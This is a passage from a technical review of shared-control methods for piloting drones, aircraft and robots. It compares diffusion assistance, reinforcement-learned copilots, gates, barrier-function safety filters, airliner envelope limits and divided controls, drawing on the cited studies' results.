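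An action generated from pure noise would ignore the pilot, so Yoneda and colleagues start from the pilot's command and add only some of the noise:

noisy command = √ā × u_h + √(1 − ā) × random noise

The number ā falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the number of noise steps grows. The network then removes the noise in the same number of steps, and the system sends the result to the vehicle. The *forward diffusion ratio* is the number of noise steps used divided by the total number available. With a total of 50 steps and a ratio of 0.4, the system adds noise in 20 steps and removes it in 20.

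The ratio determines how closely the final action follows the pilot's command and how closely it follows the demonstrations. Suppose that half the demonstrators passed a mast on the left and half on the right, and that the pilot commands a weak left turn of −0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. If ā is 0.8, the noisy command still points left about 88% of the time, and removing the noise will usually give a proper left turn. If ā is 0.2, the noisy command points left only 62% of the time. With full noise, left and right are equally likely, though either turn would be a good one. Unlike a weighted average, the method doesn't tend to settle on a middle course, because no demonstrator flew one.

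In the experiments, success rose with the ratio and then fell. In a simple task with two goals, the simulated pilot struggled at a low ratio, reached its intended goal at a medium one, and ended up at each goal about equally often at a ratio near 1. In Lunar Lander, a ratio of 0.4 raised the noisy pilot's success rate from 21% to 68% and the laggy pilot's from 21% to 75%.

People did much worse than the simulated pilots. When seventeen people played Lunar Lander, their success rate rose from 1.8% alone to 32.4% with help, but 61% of their assisted attempts still ended in a crash or out of bounds. The improvement is large, but far smaller than tests on simulated pilots alone would have suggested.

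One possible reason is that pilots get into states the demonstrators never visited, where the network has no examples to follow. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The method also assumes that the demonstrations include whatever the pilot wants to do. The method itself needs no reward, but the Lunar Lander demonstrations came from a controller that Yoneda and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning and that could see the landing site.

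Removing noise step by step is slow because the network must run many times for each command. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to remove the noise in one step. It adds no noise to the pilot's command and treats it as an expert's command that is already noisy. The game Lunar Lander runs at 50 frames a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each frame. The one-step method cut the time per command there from 10–19 milliseconds to about 1 or 2. It did better than the older method with three of four simulated pilots, but worse with the fourth, which made every command too weak (80% success against 93%).

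Guiding a diffusion model with a person's commands can also make it perform worse. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on expert demonstrations of threading a nut onto a bolt with a simulated robot arm. The model scored 61% on a measure of task progress when it worked alone, but at most 34% when combined with simulated operators, even expert ones. Other systems use diffusion controllers to decide when to intervene, which makes them gates.

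### Landing on the wrong platform

The most thorough studies of learned help in flight concern drone landings. In *Learning to Assist Drone Landings* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2020), 33 people used a web browser to land a simulated drone on one of five platforms arranged in a row. They saw the drone from a distance, which made its depth hard to judge. The controller had a downward-facing depth camera but wasn't told which platform was the target.

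| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the instructed platform | 26.4% | 74.9% |
| Landed on the nearest platform | 29.5% | 93.8% |
| Median distance from the instructed platform's centre | 1.06 m | 0.29 m |
| Mean distance from the instructed platform's centre | 1.35 m | 1.02 m |

The gap between 74.9% and 93.8% consists of safe landings in the wrong place. These landings also explain why the median error fell so much more than the mean. Most assisted landings were close to the right centre, but a second cluster was about 4 metres away, the distance between platforms.

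Novices often came down between two platforms, and the controller had to choose one. It chose correctly 79% of the time. In two-thirds of the wrong landings, the pilot had been trying to descend, perhaps without knowing which platform was below. In another fifth, the pilot had done little or nothing, so the controller had almost no evidence of which one the pilot wanted.

Backman and colleagues argue that a pilot would rather land safely in the wrong place than crash. This is usually true when a drone is flying over empty platforms, but a pilot may have avoided a platform because someone was standing on it.

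### An equal average that isn't equal

In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022) moved the experiment to a real drone. The pilot and controller each command a three-dimensional velocity, and the drone flies at the average of the two, so the arbitration weight is fixed at 0.5.

Averaging works differently here because the controller sees the pilot's command and learned to fly with its output averaged with that command. To make the drone move at velocity v, it must output 2v − u_h, where u_h is the pilot's command. If the pilot commands 0.4 metres per second forward when the drone is already above the platform, the controller can output 0.4 backward, and the drone stops. The controller can output up to 1.2 metres per second, while the average command of unassisted participants ranged from 0.09 to 0.44. The controller could therefore stop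 or reverse most commands, even though both inputs had equal weight.

In principle, this training also deals with the mast problem. A controller that cancelled the pilot's turn would hit the mast in simulation and lose reward, so it should learn to turn the same way as the pilot. The training scenes had platforms but no masts, so the study didn't test this.

A penalty for disagreeing with the pilot restrains the controller. At every step, the reward subtracts 0.375 times the difference between the two commands. It also subtracts 12 points for each metre between the landing point and the centre of the pilot's platform, adds 5 if all four legs are on a platform or subtracts 5 if they are not, and penalises speed near the ground.

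In the example above, the two commands differ by 0.8 metres per second, which gives a penalty of 0.3 points per step. At five steps a second, holding the drone still against the pilot's command loses 1.5 points a second, as much as landing 12.5 centimetres further from the centre (ignoring the discount on later rewards). A short correction near the platform is worth this penalty, but opposing the pilot for a long time in mid-air usually isn't.

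The trained controller did little when the drone was more than 1.5 metres from the target, where the pilot's goal was still unclear. It did more as the drone got closer, and less again in the last 30 centimetres, where the drone was already nearly in place.

### Training with the answer in view

Backman and colleagues train their controller with simulated pilots, whose goals are known. They use two networks, an "actor" that issues commands and a "critic" that estimates the value of those commands. The critic can be given the true goal during training because only the actor flies with real pilots. The actor must infer the goal from the pilot's commands, using a memory of earlier steps.

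The controller learned much faster when its critic could see the goal. Without that information, it landed safely on the right platform in 55% of simulated landings by the end of training. The versions whose critic saw the goal reached that rate within the first 22% of training.

The simulated pilots vary in four ways: how readily they go along with the controller, how skilled they are, how sharply they move the stick, and how fast they like to fly. Training draws each quality at random for every landing. The pilot starts with a wrong idea of where the platform is and revises it at each step:

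new estimate = old estimate + c(u_r − u_h)/K₁ + s(true position − old estimate)/K₂

Here c is the pilot's willingness to conform and s is the pilot's skill, both ranging from 0 to 1, and K₁ and K₂ are scaling constants. A conforming pilot takes the controller's disagreement as a hint about where the platform is, while a skilled pilot sees the mistake without that hint. A pilot who doesn't conform adds up the past differences between the two commands and steers harder against them. The controller is therefore exposed to pilots who accept its help as well as those who resist it.

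### What 28 pilots did with it

Twenty-eight people each attempted ten landings alone and ten with help. They stood 11 metres behind the centre of a grid of nine platforms, each half a metre square, under lights arranged so that the drone's shadow would not help them. To succeed, they had to land on the right platform, slowly enough, and without triggering the safety system.

| | Without help | With help |
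|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 51.4% | 98.2% |
| Mean distance from the centre | 0.325 m | 0.091 m |
| Time per metre of starting distance | 10.3 s | 6.9 s |

The worst assisted participant succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the best unassisted participant. When participants had assistance, their drone experience made no detectable difference. Most had five hours of experience or less, so this result is weak evidence about trained pilots.

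Part of the improvement probably came from better sensing. Most unassisted failures were landings that fell short, and 68% of participants said judging depth was the hardest part. The controller had two depth cameras pointing down and received the drone's position from a motion-capture system. Some participants suggested that a downward-facing camera or a laser pointer would make the task easier. The study didn't compare the controller with either, so it can't show how much of the gain required sharing control.

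Participants disagreed about how unobtrusive the help should be. Some liked it because they hardly noticed it, while 21% disliked not knowing what it was doing. Another 18% disliked that it landed automatically near the platform when they still wanted to adjust the drone's position, and some wanted sole control of the throttle.

In a separate simulation, Backman and colleagues compared their controller with their own versions of two earlier methods, using simulated pilots from all three projects. Their controller had an average landing error of 0.08 metres, compared with 0.33 for Reddy and colleagues' method and 0.40 for Javdani and colleagues'. It also changed the pilot's commands the least. Reddy and colleagues' method was limited to 27 fixed velocities, and it failed to learn when the platforms moved between training flights. Javdani and colleagues' method produced the most direct routes,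 but it required the position of every platform.

### Who the controller practises with

Most of these reinforcement-learning projects trained their controllers with simulated pilots, because training takes more flying than people can do. Schaff and Walter trained each controller for 100 million steps, which is 23 days of non-stop play at Lunar Lander's 50 steps a second. A controller trained this way learns to help pilots who fly like its simulated pilot.

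Reddy and colleagues measured this by training controllers with one simulated pilot and testing them with another. The table gives success rates over 100 games each:

| Controller trained with | Tested with no input | Direction-only pilot | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 2% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Direction-only pilot | 18% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Laggy pilot | 0% | 0% | 31% | 23% |
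| Noisy pilot | 10% | 10% | 38% | 21% |

With so few games, differences of less than about ten points could easily be chance. The large differences are in the column for the direction-only pilot, which uses the thrusters to point at the site and leaves the flying to the controller. The controller trained with this pilot succeeded 46% of the time, while the one trained with the laggy pilot never did. Laggy and noisy pilots both make flawed attempts to fly properly, so a controller trained with one could also help the other.

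In the laggy column, even a controller trained with no pilot input did about as well as the others. This supports training a controller alone first and then adjusting it with a person, as Reddy and colleagues did in their user studies.

Schaff and Walter found that a controller trained with one pilot can make another pilot perform worse. In their drone task, the noisy pilot reached the target 77% of the time alone but less than 1% of the time with a controller trained on the laggy pilot, though it also crashed less with that controller. The controller had learned to hold the drone steady rather than let it travel.

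For their user studies, they instead recorded novices (nine in Lunar Lander and fourteen in the drone task) and trained a network to imitate each one. In Lunar Lander, the imitations crashed in 99.6% of games on their own. A controller trained with the laggy pilot reduced the crash rate only to 98.8%, while one trained with the imitations reduced it to 1.5%. Even with that controller, the imitations almost never landed at the site.

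More varied simulated pilots helped Backman and colleagues too. Their earlier simulated pilots had only willingness to conform and skill, two of the four qualities. A controller trained with those pilots succeeded in 81.6% of 1,000 simulated landings, and one trained with the four-quality pilots succeeded in 96.4%. The test used four-quality pilots, which favoured the second controller. The high success rate with real people is better evidence that the four qualities captured something important.

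Sha and colleagues build a simulated pilot from less than five minutes of recordings. It finds the recorded commands most similar to the current one, picks one at random, with closer matches more likely, and replays the few commands that followed it. Small random disturbances add variety. The simulated pilot therefore stays close to what a person did, whereas an imitation network can behave strangely when the controller's corrections take it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

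They used it to train a controller that, like Schaff and Walter's, adds corrections during assembly tasks with a robot arm. In simulated nut threading, the controller raised the look-up pilot's progress score from 16% to 81%. It also helped the four other types of pilot they tried, although the imitation pilot reached only 21%. A controller trained with the imitation pilot scored 2% or less with every pilot, including the one it had trained with. At inserting a peg, however, an expert simulated pilot scored 99% alone and 93% with the new controller.

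In a study with 16 people and a real robot arm, the new controller raised success rates on all three tasks. This is good evidence for the look-up method in slow, precise work. Sha and colleagues didn't test the method on a drone, which keeps moving after a poor correction, whereas an arm can often stop and try again.

### When help changes the pilot

Sha and colleagues point out that their method assumes people behave the same way with help as without it. That assumption did not hold in Backman and colleagues' study, where participants flew faster, descended more steeply and aimed less carefully as they came to trust the controller. Some described themselves as reckless. People improved with practice when unassisted, but with assistance their mean landing error rose from 0.08 metres in the early landings to 0.11 metres in later ones, and four of the five failures came in the last four landings.

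Backman and colleagues suggest that participants may just have been curious about what the controller could handle, since little was at stake. They also worry that long use could erode piloting skill. A simulated pilot with fixed qualities can't prepare a controller for pilots who grow careless over ten landings or lose skill over longer use.

*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) aims to improve the pilot's own skill while assisting them. The method estimates which situations a person is ready to learn from and steers towards them. In tests with simulated Lunar Lander pilots and 60 people in a driving simulator, it improved unassisted skill by up to seven times as much as ordinary blending, with half as many collisions as practising alone. It needs an expert controller to begin with, and longer studies are needed to show whether the skill lasts.

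## When should the controller refuse all or part of a pilot's command?

Most of the learned controllers described so far can alter any command, including a good one, and users often complained that the controllers resisted them. A designer can instead have the controller pass commands unchanged unless one is bad enough to refuse. The designer must then decide how the controller recognises a bad command and how much of it to refuse. A gate refuses the whole command, while a partial veto refuses only the part that breaks a limit. The designer can also decide in advance who commands what by dividing the controls by axis, giving one control to the pilot and another to the controller.

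### A gate that needs every goal to agree

Comparing the value of the pilot's command with the value of the controller's is difficult when only the pilot knows the goal. Steering left is a good command if the pilot wants the left-hand landing site and a bad one otherwise. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, deal with this by making the comparison for every possible goal. IDA stands for Interventional Diffusion Assistance, and its controller is a diffusion model like the one Yoneda and colleagues built. The gate computes

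A = average over goals g of sign[ Q(s, u_r | g) − Q(s, u_h | g) ]

where Q(s, u | g) is the estimated value of command u in state s if the goal is g. The sign is +1 if the controller's command is better for that goal and −1 if the pilot's is. The controller acts only when A equals 1, which means that its command is better for every goal.

Suppose a lander is above three possible sites. In one situation, the pilot steers left and the controller would go straight down. In another, the pilot has cut the engine close to the ground and the controller would fire it. The estimated values might be:

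| Site | Pilot steers left | Controller goes straight down | Pilot cuts engine | Controller fires engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 6 | −60 | 5 |
| Centre | 5 | 7 | −55 | 7 |
| Right | 2 | 6 | −60 | 5 |

When the pilot steers left, the signs are −1, +1 and +1, so A is 1/3 and the pilot keeps control. When the pilot cuts the engine, all three signs are +1, so A is 1 and the controller fires the engine.

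The gate uses only the signs, so it doesn't account for how much better or worse a command is. If steering left were slightly better for the left-hand site but led to a crash on the way to the other two, the pilot would still keep control. Yet the gate replaces a command that is only 0.1 points worse for every site, even though Reddy and colleagues' tolerance would probably allow that command. McMahan and colleagues consider it an advantage that their gate has no tolerance to tune.

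The gate also requires a set of possible goals. When the goals are unknown, McMahan and colleagues use randomly sampled nearby positions instead. They tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm with a noisy simulated pilot. The pilot hit 1.6 targets a minute alone, 3.3 with the gate and known goals, and 2.9 with the gate and sampled goals. With constant help from the diffusion controller, the arm hit no targets, even with an expert pilot who hit 18.8 a minute alone. The gate left the expert's performance unchanged.

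### More landings and more crashes

Eight people with no experience of Lunar Lander then played 90 games alone, 90 with constant help and 90 with the gate, without knowing which was which.

| | Landed at the site | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Constant help | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Gate | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

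The gate had by far the highest success rate, but players crashed more than twice as often with it as with constant help. Per 100 games, the gate produced 23.5 more successful landings and 4.6 more crashes. That trade is good in a game but probably bad with passengers on board, since a pilot who runs out of time or lands in the wrong place can usually try again. McMahan and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in crashes, and with eight players it could be due to chance.

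Constant help might have done better with a different forward diffusion ratio. McMahan and colleagues used 0.2, while Yoneda and colleagues used 0.4 for their Lunar Lander results.

The gate acted mostly at the start of each game, when a random push unsettled the craft, and again near touchdown. Players found the gate easier to use than constant help and felt more in control with it. They thought their inputs mattered about as much with the gate as when they flew alone.

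Tests with simulated pilots suggest that the gate accounts for much of the improvement. When McMahan and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with an ordinary neural network, the noisy pilot landed 54% of the time with constant help and 83% with the gate. With the diffusion model, the corresponding rates were 75% and 83%.

### What the gate's guarantee covers

McMahan and colleagues also prove that a nearly optimal pilot does at least as well with the gate as alone, and that a very poor pilot does at least as well with the gate as with constant help. They conclude that the method "does not degrade human performance". This goes further than what they proved, because most pilots are neither nearly optimal nor very poor.

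For a pilot in between, the proof gives only

J_gate ≥ J_pilot − β × D × R × [γ/(1 − γ)]²

Here J is the expected total reward, R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward possible in one step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. D measures, on a scale from 0 to 2, how much the pilot's and controller's choices differ, and β is roughly the share of that difference that the gate acts on.

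With a typical discount of 0.99, the term in square brackets is 99, and its square is 9,801. If β is 0.1 and D is 1, the formula limits the pilot's loss from the gate to about 980R. But no two ways of flying can differ by more than R/(1 − γ), or 100R, so this limit is uninformative. At D = 1, it falls below 100R only when β is below about 0.01. The guarantee for nearly optimal pilots covers the case where β is close to zero, when the gate almost never acts and so can hardly do harm.

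The proof of the guarantee for very poor pilots has a gap. It assumes that whenever the gate leaves the pilot in control, the controller's command is no better for any goal. But the gate overrides the pilot only when the controller's command is better for every goal, so it can leave her in control when the controller's command is better for some goals. In the table of landing sites, the gate lets the pilot steer left, even though her command is worth 2 and the controller's is worth 6 if she wants the right-hand site. A pilot who confused left and right could choose the worst command for her own goal every time and never trigger the gate.

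Another problem is that the values come from an expert trained by reinforcement learning and are calculated as if that expert will fly every step after the current one. A fast, steep approach may have a high value if the expert will finish it but a low one if a novice has to, so the gate could pass a command that leaves the pilot in a situation she can't handle. McMahan and colleagues also found that the value estimates were poor in unfamiliar states unless training started from randomly chosen states. The case for the gate therefore rests on the experiments, which so far cover a game and a simulated arm.

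### Gating on where the pilot looks

A controller can decide whether to refuse a command by assessing the pilot rather than the command itself. *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) describes Air-Guardian, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology system that takes over when the pilot seems to be looking in the wrong place.

The controller is a neural network that learned to fly by imitating experts. An algorithm traces which parts of the image most influenced the network's output, and this gives a map of its "attention". An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. The system reduces each map to a single point, its weighted centre:

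centre = sum of (weight × position) / sum of weights

The controller flies the aircraft if the distance between the two centres is greater than a threshold. Otherwise the pilot does. The formula in the preprint reverses the inequality, which would give the controller command whenever the centres were close together. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper's text and MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* both describe the rule as given here.

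Six people with no training for the task flew a simulated aeroplane through a canyon, ten times with the system and ten times without it. They collided in 46% of flights without the system and 23% with it. Yin and colleagues say they chose untrained people because their controller was no better than a professional pilot.

This result doesn't show that gaze was a good signal. If the controller flew better than the participants, giving it control at random moments would also have reduced collisions. A fair test would compare the gaze rule with random takeovers that put the controller in charge for the same share of the flight.

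A difference between where the pilot looks and where the network attends does not necessarily mean that the pilot has made a mistake. The pilot may be looking at an instrument, or at a hazard that the network has never learned to recognise. In the descent example from the first section, the pilot looks at the cable on the right while the network attends to the pad, so Air-Guardian could take control from her because she had seen the danger.

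Using only the centre of each map can also mislead. Suppose the network attends equally to an obstacle 20 pixels from the left edge of the image and a waypoint 80 pixels from it. The centre of its attention is then 50 pixels from the edge, where there may be nothing. A pilot looking straight at the obstacle is 30 pixels away from that centre and may lose control as a result. Yin and colleagues chose a type of network whose attention tends to settle on the goal, which makes this error less likely but also means the network gives obstacles less weight.

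A pilot can also look at the right thing and still steer badly. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't guarantee safety in this case, because it doesn't check the pilot's command when the two gazes agree. They suggest adding safety limits.

Six people also tested the system on a real quadrotor, which they flew towards a red chair. With the system on, the drone's top speed was 29% lower and its largest deviation from a straight path was 17% smaller. For the main results, however, the "pilot's attention" came from a network trained to imitate one pilot rather than from the participants' eyes, so these flights provide little evidence about gaze.

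Gaze may be more useful as evidence of what a person intends. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) gives a vision-language model camera images, a driver's inputs and the plan of an automatic driving system. The model chooses the driver's plan, the automatic plan or a combination. In one scenario, the driver brakes hard and glances left. The model infers that the driver is giving way to a fire engine or to crossing traffic, whereas Air-Guardian might have treated the glance as a lapse in attention.

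People who reviewed the model's choices agreed with 92% of them, but they were judging prepared scenarios, not driving. The method also chooses between plans that last several seconds, such as stopping or changing lanes, while a pilot correcting for a gust needs a response much sooner.

### Removing only the dangerous part

Gates discard whatever was good in a refused command. A *safety filter* keeps as much of the command as it can. At each moment it solves a small optimisation problem:

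minimise ‖u − u_h‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −k × h

The first part minimizes the difference between the applied command u and the pilot's command u_h. In the second part, h measures the distance from danger and is positive while the aircraft is safe. It can shrink no faster than the rate constant k times its current value. Engineers call a suitable h a *control barrier function*.

For a descending drone, h can be its height above a floor it must not cross. If k is 0.5 per second and the drone is 10 metres above the floor, the fastest permitted descent is 0.5 × 10 = 5 metres per second. The filter reduces a commanded descent of 8 metres per second to 5 and passes a commanded descent of 3 unchanged. If the pilot also steers left at 2 metres per second, the filter doesn't change that part of the command, because moving left doesn't affect the height.

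The speed limit tightens as the drone descends, from 2 metres per second at 4 metres above the floor to 0.5 at 1 metre. If the pilot holds the stick fully down, the drone will be 3.7 metres above the floor after two seconds and 1.4 metres above it after four. In theory it never reaches the floor, so a drone that has to land needs the floor set below the ground. If the floor is 1 metre below the ground, the filter permits a touchdown at 0.5 metres per second.

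A larger k gives the pilot more freedom but makes the filter act later. At k = 2, the filter allows a descent of 8 metres per second until the drone is 4 metres above the floor. To follow the limit from there, the drone must decelerate at 16 metres per second squared, which many drones can't do.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle of the smallest sufficient change across a whole mission. A designer sets a requirement, such as a maximum probability of entering a forbidden area. The method uses recordings to learn a model of how people tend to act, then looks for the smallest change to that behavior that meets the requirement. One case study is a drone that must patrol certain regions while avoiding enemy aircraft. The guarantee holds only if the models of the person and the surroundings are accurate.

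A filter can also correct the output of another arbitration rule. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) apply one after blending in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, because blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one, as happened at the mast. In their tests with a robot arm, the filter kept the arm farther from obstacles without making it worse at the task, and users trusted it more. At the mast, such a filter could stop a quadrotor before it hit, but might leave it hovering there while the pilot and controller still commanded opposite directions. An aeroplane can't stop, so its filter would have to choose which side of the mast to pass in time to avoid it.

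### What goes wrong when the limit is wrong

The descent filter depends on an accurate measurement of the drone's height. If the altimeter reads 2 metres too high, the filter calculates a height of 2 metres when the drone is already at the floor. It then permits a descent of 1 metre per second, and the drone descends through the floor. If the altimeter reads 2 metres too low, the drone stops 2 metres above the floor, however hard the pilot pushes.

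A proportional error is less dangerous than a constant one because it shrinks as the drone approaches the floor. If the drone descends 20% faster than commanded, its height falls at 0.6h per second instead of 0.5h and still never reaches zero. The controller doesn't protect against hazards missing from h, such as the cable.

The filter can also command something the aircraft can't do. Suppose the drone is already descending at 8 metres per second when the filter switches on, 10 metres above the floor. If it can slow down by at most 3 metres per second each second, it needs 8²/(2 × 3) = 10.7 metres to stop. The filter will command 5 metres per second, but no command can keep the drone above the floor.

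A safety filter that considers only the distance to an obstacle can brake too late. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) studies this problem, which is worst when a drone approaches an obstacle quickly, starts close to the limit or meets several obstacles at once. Part of the difficulty is that motors change a drone's acceleration, which takes time to change its speed and then its position. A better filter therefore has to consider speed as well as distance, and start braking while there is still room.

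Designers can allow for small violations of a safety limit by placing it some distance from the actual danger. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a real quadrotor flew down a hallway full of obstacles with a commanded speed of 1 metre per second. The drone stayed within all the original safety limits, but the single measure that combined them sometimes fell slightly below its limit of zero. The paper attributes this to modelling errors and changing observations.

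### Learning the limit

Height above a floor is easy to write down. The boundary between a turn that a vehicle can complete and one that it can't is much harder, so some researchers train a network to estimate it. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, do this for racing cars, using a different kind of action value:

Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

Here g(x) is the present safety margin, such as the distance to the edge of the track, x′ is the next state and u′ is the next action. The action value is the smallest margin the car will ever have, assuming the best possible driving after the current action. If the margins ahead are 3, 2, 0.5 and 4 metres, the value is 0.5. If the value is negative, the car will leave the track or hit something whatever the driver does next. An ordinary action value adds up future rewards instead, so a large enough reward can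 make up for a risk of crashing.

This value can be computed without knowing the driver's goal. Driving off the track is a failure for every driver, so Oh and colleagues avoid comparing goals, which McMahan and colleagues' gate has to do. A drone pilot's goal can still matter, because inspecting a wall requires flying closer to it than passing by does.

Oh and colleagues compare their filter with a *last-resort* filter, which does nothing until the car reaches the last point from which it can still avoid failure, and then takes over completely. This makes it a gate, which gives the driver the most freedom but also intervenes the most abruptly.

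In the descent example, suppose the drone is descending at a steady 5 metres per second and can slow down by 3 metres per second every second. The filter with k = 0.5 begins to act 10 metres above the floor and gradually lowers the permitted speed. A last-resort filter does nothing until the drone is 5²/(2 × 3) = 4.2 metres above the floor, then commands full braking whatever the pilot is doing. The smoother filter restricts a pilot who might have slowed down anyway.

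In Oh and colleagues' study, 83 people drove in a realistic racing simulator. Compared with no help, the smooth filter made driving safer and drivers more satisfied, without reducing their comfort or sense of control. Compared with the last-resort filter, it improved satisfaction, comfort and sense of control, and was at least as safe. This is good evidence that people prefer early, partial corrections to late, complete ones, and the study was much larger than those of the gates. However, a pilot may not know why the controller is limiting a command, whereas a racing driver can see the corner that the filter is braking for.

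There is less flight evidence for learned filters. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), a person flew a real multirotor in a forest and deliberately tried to hit tree trunks and foliage. The learned filter slowed the drone and steered it away. This demonstration doesn't show how often the filter would interfere with a pilot who was trying to fly well.

### Hard and soft limits in airliners

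Among conventional systems, the Airbus bank limit of 67° is a *hard* limit, while the Boeing 777 has *soft* limits, which a pilot can push past. A hard limit is a partial veto as this report uses the term, whereas a soft limit only makes the dangerous command harder to give. The next section explains how forces on the stick do this.

The main argument for hard limits is that they let the pilot react faster in an emergency. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will give the steepest climb available without stalling the aircraft or overloading the wings. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge how far to exceed it while trying to avoid the ground.

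The main argument for soft limits is that designers set limits with a margin, and an emergency may justify using that margin. Airbus's normal law limits the load factor to 2.5 g with the flaps up, which is also the load that certification rules typically require an airliner to withstand without permanent damage. The rules add a safety factor of 1.5, so the structure should survive 3.75 g at least briefly, and a pilot might reasonably accept permanent damage to the aircraft to avoid a collision.

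Hard limits also depend on sensors, which can give false readings. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas Flight 72 pitched sharply nose-down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found that one of its air data units had sent false angle-of-attack readings, and that the flight control computers had responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling. The altimeter in the descent example posed the same problem, but this airliner had three air data units and extensive checks on their data.

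The choice between a hard and a soft limit depends on whether the pilot or the limit is more likely to be wrong. Engineers can test a structural limit by loading a wing until it breaks. They have no equally direct test for a limit that a neural network has estimated, which is a reason to make learned limits soft, at least at first.

### A gate in a fighter

The best-known gate in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the jet would follow in an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system takes over, rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g. It has saved pilots who had passed out under high g.

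NASA, which helped develop the system, ranks the system's priorities in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The pilot can also override it.

The F-16's system is a last-resort filter. It acts so late that it doesn't have to estimate whether every goal the pilot might have favours the controller, as learned gates such as McMahan and colleagues' must. A moment before a jet hits a hillside, almost no goal would make it better to carry on. The system can wait this long because a fighter can pull up hard, its designers know how it will respond, and the map shows where the ground is. Such a gate would be much harder to build for a drone flying among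 branches and cables that are on no map.

Control barrier functions, the mathematics behind smoother filters, have also been applied to fighters. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes their use on VISTA, an F-16 modified for research.

### Dividing the controls by axis

A designer can also avoid judging individual commands by giving the pilot some of the controls and the controller the rest. In the descent example from the first section, if the controller set the vertical speed and the pilot steered, the drone would descend gently at 0.4 metres per second and move left at the same speed, avoiding the cable. Some participants in Backman and colleagues' landing study wanted the opposite arrangement, in which they alone controlled the throttle.

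Whether the controller refuses all or part of a command can matter a great deal, according to a study of medical robots by Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026), *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*. Eleven doctors and two medical students steered a guidewire through a model of a patient's arteries, as they would when removing a clot from the brain. One control rotates the wire to point its tip towards a branch, and the other pushes or pulls it.

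| Who controlled the wire | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Person controls both, through the robot | 95% |
| Controller rotates, person pushes | 92–97% |
| Controller pushes, person rotates | 38% |
| Controller alone | 23% |

The learned controller did almost no harm when it rotated the wire but caused serious problems when it pushed. Fischer and colleagues explain that it often pushed the wire forward before the person had finished turning the tip, so the wire got stuck in the wrong branch. When the person pushed, they could wait until the controller had pointed the tip the right way. Six of the eleven doctors ranked the arrangement in which the controller pushed as the worst.

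The person who controls forward movement also controls the timing, and can compensate for a partner who is slow or mistaken. This suggests that the pilot should keep whichever control commits the aircraft to an action that is hard to undo. On a landing drone, that may be the throttle, even though a controller with a good altimeter could manage the descent more precisely.

The study also shows the limits of dividing the controls. No arrangement with the learned controller clearly did better than the person using the robot alone, and doctors who handled the wire directly succeeded every time. Fischer and colleagues had trained their controller to operate both controls by itself, so it did not account for what the person was doing with the other control. Training it with a human partner might have taught it to wait for the person.

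Control is also harder to divide cleanly in aircraft, because the controls affect one another. When an aeroplane banks, less of its lift points upwards, so it sinks unless someone raises the nose or adds power. In a level turn at 60° of bank, the wings must produce twice their normal lift. If the pilot controls the bank and the controller controls the pitch, the controller has to respond to every turn the pilot makes. Unlike a guidewire in an artery, an aeroplane cannot stop while one partner catches up with the other.

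## What changes when the controller pushes on the stick?

In the blends, gates and filters described so far, a computer reads the stick and then combines the pilot's command with the controller's. The stick stays where the pilot holds it, even if the aircraft is not doing what the pilot commanded. In haptic shared control, the pilot and a motor both push on the stick, and its resulting position is the command.

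In *Design and evaluation of a Flight Envelope Protection haptic feedback system* (2016), Ellerbroek, Rodriguez Martin and colleagues credit Abbink, Mulder and Boer with the idea of sharing both information and control through physical forces. A doctoral thesis, *Haptic shared control systems for helicopters based on pilot intent estimation* (2020), gives two reasons for doing so: the forces keep the operator aware of the system's state and require the operator to stay active.

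### What a passive stick leaves out

When cables connected the stick to the control surfaces, pilots could feel the air pushing on those surfaces and the shaking that comes before a stall. An Airbus sidestick has only springs and dampers, as Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020) explain in *Design of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*. The sidestick sends signals to the flight computers but receives none from them.

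*Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) describes Airbus envelope protection as a kind of mixing that happens "under the hood". If the computers cut back a pilot's pull, the stick feels the same as if they had applied it in full. A pilot whose aircraft responds strangely has to work out why. Ellerbroek and colleagues point out that the cause could be damage, the protection system or, if the two pilots' sticks aren't mechanically linked, the other pilot's input.

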